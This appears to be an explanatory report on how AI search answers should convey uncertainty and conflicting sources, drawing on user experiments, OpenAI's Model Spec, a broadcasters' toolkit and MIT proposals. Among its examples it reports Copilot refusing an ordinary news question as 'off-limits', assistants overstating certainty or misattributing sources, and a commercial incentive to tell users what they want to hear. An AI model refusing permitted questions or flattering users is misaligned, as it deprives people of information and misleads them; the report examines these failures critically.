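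In the main experiment, 308 participants each used a fictional AI system called Theta to help answer eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The team had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that half were wrong. Each answer came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search for themselves.

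| Feature | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Increased | Increased |
| Sources | Increased, but less than with an explanation | Decreased |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not tested | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

Sources therefore met the test for a useful display, while explanations had the same drawback as the reassuring links in the invented example. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

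The result for contradictions is less certain because it comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In the earlier sessions, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but said in the same reply that each city had hosted twice. The contradiction could show a reader that something was wrong without opening a link. Training a model to write smoother explanations might remove such clues without making its answers more accurate.

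### How the results fit together

The two findings on sources can both be true, though they seem to disagree. In the MIT experiment, references raised trust whether or not they were valid, while in the Theta experiment they helped people reject wrong answers. Suppose sources raise acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lower acceptance of wrong ones by 4. If the system is right 91% of the time, overall acceptance rises by 0.91 × 6 − 0.09 × 4, or about 5 points. An experiment that measured only average trust would show that sources make people more trusting, but not that they also help people catch errors.

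The tasks also gave people different reasons to open a link. Theta's questions had definite answers, and a page with population figures could settle the one about Brazil. Participants in the MIT experiment only had to rate the text, and no single page could settle whether gun control reduces crime. That experiment also varied the quality of the links but not of the answer, so it couldn't show whether good links help people spot bad answers.

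The results on highlighting conflict less than they first appear to. Spatharioti and colleagues found no significant effect on rated reliability, but their groups had only about 40 people each. Their ratings followed the same pattern as the MIT data, falling most when only the doubtful parts were colored. A display can therefore lower trust slightly while greatly improving decisions. The car shoppers could act on their doubts by asking again, but people in the MIT highlighting group could not.

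The same difference explains why matching the wording to the model's confidence improved estimates but not answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Uncertainty displays seem most useful when checking is easy and likely to turn up better information, as with a highlighted number that links to the manufacturer's specifications. A note at the bottom of the page that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't show users what to check.

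Most of these experiments used systems that were wrong about half the time, at least on the questions that mattered. This makes errors common enough to study but also makes warnings look more useful than they would be in a product that is usually right. The models date from 2024 or earlier. People's reactions to links and hedges may change more slowly than the models' error rates, but users who have since seen thousands of AI answers may react differently.

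### Showing readers the conflict

As of 2026, few experiments have shown people two conflicting sources and then measured their judgment. The MIT experiment comes close, because the researchers used orange highlighting for claims with conflicting evidence. But they told participants that orange could also mean Google had found nothing relevant, and participants saw neither the conflicting claim nor who had made it.

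The color scheme also didn't make clear how to mark a claim with evidence for and against it. The claim "40,000 people attended the festival" would qualify for green because the newspaper supports it, and for orange because the council's figure contradicts it.

In February 2026, Aral and colleagues nevertheless recommended both confidence highlighting and badges for contested claims, arguing that these reduce overreliance without slowing users down. They cite the car experiment, which tested highlighting but not badges. Highlighting also slowed those participants somewhat, because more of them asked a second question.

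Some conflicts have no known answer, so a test of conflict displays would need a different measure from the share of right and wrong answers that readers accept. It could ask readers how likely they think a figure is to be right. In the festival example, each figure has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that readers of "40,000 people attended" give the figure a 95% chance, and that a "disputed" badge lowers this to 10%. The badge would greatly reduce trust, but the readers' estimate would still be 40 points too low, compared with 45 points too high before. Naming the newspaper and the council beside their figures might bring readers closer to 50%, and an experiment could test this with the same question.

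## What developers and researchers say an answer should show

Few experiments have tested ways to show readers that sources conflict, but AI companies, broadcasters and researchers have published views on what a good answer should contain. They agree a good deal about uncertainty and less about citations. The researchers ask most clearly for answers to point out disagreement between sources.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

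OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

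The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has detailed guidance on doubt and disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the newer version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two "philosophically and practically similar" overall, though individual rules may have changed.

In the 2025 version, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support when answering factual questions. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance. If there are several significant views, it should present the best arguments for each and allocate attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality".

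The examples of false neutrality are easy. In one, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the model should simply answer yes. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 revision have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should express doubt whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless asked. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

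The order alone doesn't determine when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −10 and −30 points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the average scores are:

- Confident answer: 10p − 30(1 − p)
- Hedged answer: 8p − 10(1 − p)
- No answer: 0

With these values, a hedged answer beats no answer when p is above 56% (10/18), and a confident answer beats a hedged one when p is above 91% (20/22). Giving no answer is therefore better than giving either of the festival figures. Neither the ranking nor scoring that penalizes errors includes an option for reporting both figures.

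OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty, including outdated information and questions that nobody can answer definitively, but not disagreement between sources. Its suggested phrases include "If my sources are correct", but "If my sources are correct, about 40,000 people attended" would still leave out the council's figure. A separate rule treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. That rule would cover a model that processed the council's page and deliberately left it out, but probably not a system that unintentionally excluded the page when selecting passages.

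One example in the Spec may hide a disagreement between sources. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web and give an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data. OpenAI marks an answer with the 2022 census figure, 6,109,644, as a violation because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. But the estimate is 14% higher than the census figure. Even if the census took place at the start of 2022, the population would have had to grow by about 4.5% a year to reach the estimate, faster than almost any country grows. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from disagreement between the sources rather than population growth, and a better answer would give both figures.

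The recommended answer also gives an exact population figure. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells the model to round numbers it is unsure of, for example by saying "over 100" extinct species rather than "127".

Developers and users can override many of these defaults. For example, a developer can tell the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about this instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customizations must not introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming an informed opinion. The guidance on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest level of authority. Mowshowitz describes guidelines as weak defaults that a model can set aside without an explicit instruction.

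Two of the defaults conflict when a user asks a leading question. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, but the model should usually write a one-sided argument when asked for one. A person who asks why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, as in the DeepTRACE study, might want an argument for that claim or an assessment of it.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. It is easy to check whether a model followed a rule such as "give both figures when two pages differ", but the rule would also apply where the pages don't really conflict, as with the Titanic's sailing date. A model that relies on judgment could tell these cases apart, but outsiders would find it harder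 to check whether it had judged well.

### The broadcasters' toolkit

The BBC and EBU published *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) as a companion to their study of news answers. It lists four components of a good answer, which closely match the study's criteria. One of them, context, includes conveying "the level of certainty that is warranted" about a statement.

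An answer can be wrong because it is more definite than the facts. When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked Perplexity whether surrogacy was legal in the Czech Republic, the answer presented it as completely banned, but Czech law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

The toolkit describes 38 ways answers fail. One is omitting an important viewpoint, which includes failing to explain how strong the opposing views are and "implying false balance or consensus". This definition covers both hiding a real dispute and inventing one, but its two examples show only missing or blurred viewpoints.

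In one example, the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Perplexity why Ukraine couldn't join NATO. The answer included the claims that a country at war cannot join and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion, but did not make clear that these came from opposing sides. Including both positions was not enough, because a reader could take them for parts of a single explanation.

None of the 38 failures is specifically about two sources reporting different facts. Leaving out the council's festival figure would probably count as omitting a significant detail, which is a separate category from omitting a viewpoint. A journalist can use either label, but anyone counting hidden source conflicts would have to search both categories.

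OpenAI and the broadcasters both reject the idea that declining to answer a controversial question is neutral. OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is "itself a form of agenda". Yezza and colleagues give the example of Copilot declining to answer a question from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about a doctor accused of abusing patients, because the topic was "off-limits". The case was one of the country's biggest news stories.

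### Proposals from MIT

In February 2026, Aral and colleagues proposed that AI search provide a citation for every nontrivial claim, taking the reader to the supporting passage in one click. They also proposed highlighting that shows confidence, badges on contested claims, and quotas to ensure that answers draw on a diverse set of reliable sources. When reputable sources disagree, they write, the system should point out the disagreement instead of letting it be "washed out by AI synthesis".

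This requires more citations than the other standards do. OpenAI's 2025 guidance on presenting several perspectives calls for citations "when appropriate", and the broadcasters want them for key claims. The difference matters for facts that seem obvious. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini justified the lack of links to NOS by calling the country's status a widely known fact. A system could also omit citations under the MIT proposal by treating such a claim as trivial.

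Citing every claim would not by itself reveal the festival conflict, but a diversity quota might if it led the system to include the council's page. The quota would have to count where the information originated, not just how many websites carried it.

Yezza and colleagues describe an answer that obscured where its information came from. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Perplexity about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, and Perplexity credited RTBF with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies.

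Aral and colleagues also suggest a "two-click rule", under which people making important decisions open at least two primary sources behind any AI answer. A reader who applied the rule to the single-figure festival answer would at least find that only one of its two links was a primary source.

They also want companies to publish regular statistics, such as how often people click citations and how often claims lack support. But their list doesn't include how often answers omit a disagreement, so a company could improve every number on it while its answers omit as many disagreements as before.

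### Two questions under three standards

OpenAI uses "Is the Earth flat?" as an example of a factual question. Researchers still disagree, however, about what caused the extinction of mammoths and other large Ice Age animals. The invented answers below apply the standards to both questions.

| Standard | Is the Earth flat? | What killed the mammoths and other large Ice Age animals? |
|---|---|---|
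| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 version | "No. The Earth is very nearly a sphere." | "Researchers disagree. Some mainly blame hunting, because many species vanished after people arrived. Others mainly blame climate change. Many think both played a part." |
| Broadcasters' toolkit | The same answer, with a link to a space agency | "Researchers who blame hunting point to how many species vanished after people arrived. Others point to major changes in climate. The evidence does not settle how much each contributed." Links lead to work by each side. |
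| MIT proposals | The same answer, linked to the exact passage, with no badge | "Hunting was the main cause" and "Climate change was the main cause", each with a "contested" badge and a link to the exact passage |

The standards lead to almost the same answer about the Earth. For the mammoths, the badges show that researchers disagree but don't explain why. Readers would also need a sentence about the evidence, which the MIT proposals don't rule out.

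Giving each theory one sentence also implies that they have similar support. If most specialists favored one, the answer should give it more space under OpenAI's rule and, under the broadcasters' rule, explain that it has stronger support. The model therefore has to assess the state of the research to describe the disagreement fairly, but the sources it retrieves may not include a survey of expert opinion.

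### False balance

A badge that flagged every disagreement could, like ConflictScore, encourage false balance, for example by marking the shape of the Earth as contested. Aral and colleagues avoid this by limiting their proposal to disagreements between reputable sources, while OpenAI and the broadcasters avoid it by asking for answers that reflect the strength of each view.

These limits work only if the system applies them accurately, and even a small error rate could produce many false badges. Suppose an AI search product checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are truly contested. It puts a badge on 90% of the contested claims and wrongly on 5% of the others:

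- Correct badges: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- False badges: 950 × 0.05 ≈ 48

More than half of the badges would be wrong. For 90% of them to be right, the system could wrongly mark only about 0.5% of the uncontested claims. Current models may be far from that standard, given how often they hedged needlessly in the CONFLICTS tests.

A developer could reduce false badges by requiring stronger evidence of a dispute, but would then miss more real disputes. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, which varies by subject, as does the harm from needless hedging.

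OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. This is sensible when the model is unsure, but adding doubt to a settled medical fact just because the subject is serious would be harmful.

Weighing views by their acceptance and evidence can also fail, because some popular beliefs have little evidence behind them and some well-supported new findings have few adherents. An answer could describe both acceptance and evidence, for example by saying that most doctors still recommend a treatment but the largest recent trial found no benefit. A single measure of how contested the treatment is would hide the difference between the two.

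### Who decides which sources are reputable

Any rule about reputable sources requires someone to decide which sources are reputable. Yezza and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a publisher has adequate editorial control is "inherently a question of judgement". Some of their examples are fairly clear, such as Gemini supporting a statement about Greenland with a link to another Gemini answer, and ChatGPT using a Reddit thread to explain why East Germans vote for the AfD, a right-wing party.

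The thread may show what some Germans think, but it is poor evidence for a general claim about voters. The broadcaster's reviewer wanted journalistic or academic sources instead, a preference that also favors the organizations behind the toolkit.

A reputable publisher doesn't guarantee a suitable source. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford and cited a BBC page from 2006. Official sources can also be incomplete. When RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin sources and one from a Russian embassy, and left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in power.

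Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that also rates political leaning, to measure the credibility of websites. They found that AI search cited more right-leaning and centrist sources than traditional search, and fewer left-leaning ones. If a search company used such ratings to fill its quotas, people who disputed the ratings would dispute the answers too. A government that set the quotas could favor outlets that supported it.

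The reply is that AI search companies already make these choices whenever they rank pages and select passages, so refusing to define "reputable" would only keep the criteria hidden. A published list would let outsiders object to particular entries. Systems could also rely less on a list by naming the source of each position and disclosing any relevant affiliation, as the broadcasters recommend. But readers can't judge a page the system never retrieved, so even with attribution, someone still has to choose which sources to include.

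### Longer answers and ignored badges

Qualifying an answer makes it longer, though sometimes only slightly. "About 40,000 people attended" has four words, while "The newspaper's figure is 40,000 and the council's is 25,000" has ten. The six extra words would take up about 9% of a 67-word summary. An answer that did this for every small discrepancy would be tiresome to read, which is a reason to follow OpenAI's rule of thumb and mention doubts that could change what the user does. But the system may have no information about whether the user is a curious tourist or is planning next year's festival.

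Too many citations can also burden readers. Yezza and colleagues criticize a Gemini answer that cited a source for each of 11 bird flu symptoms and had 20 sources in total, when one page covered all the main symptoms. A system that followed the MIT proposal carelessly could produce the same clutter. It could avoid this by linking several claims to one passage that supports them all.

Users may still prefer short, confident answers, and a company that qualifies its answers could lose users to a competitor that doesn't. In the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, annotators tended to find products with less precise citations more helpful, but this does not show that readers would reject a clear account of a real dispute. Constantin reports that OpenAI's revised Spec says the model should not tell people what they seem to want to hear, but a company that measures success by user ratings has an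 incentive to give them those answers.

Readers might ignore badges, as many ignore links, or might take "contested" to mean "false". In the MIT experiment on trust, orange highlighting seemed to lower trust in answers, and some of the claims it marked may have been true. Readers who come to rely on badges might also assume that nobody disputes a claim without one, but in the example of 1,000 claims, five contested claims would have no badge.

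A badge that opened to show a sentence such as "The council's count was 25,000" would reduce the first problem, because readers would see what the disagreement was about, but it would not help with the five claims that the system missed. Aral and colleagues call for randomized experiments on contested-claim badges that would measure people's confidence, accuracy, checking and decision quality.
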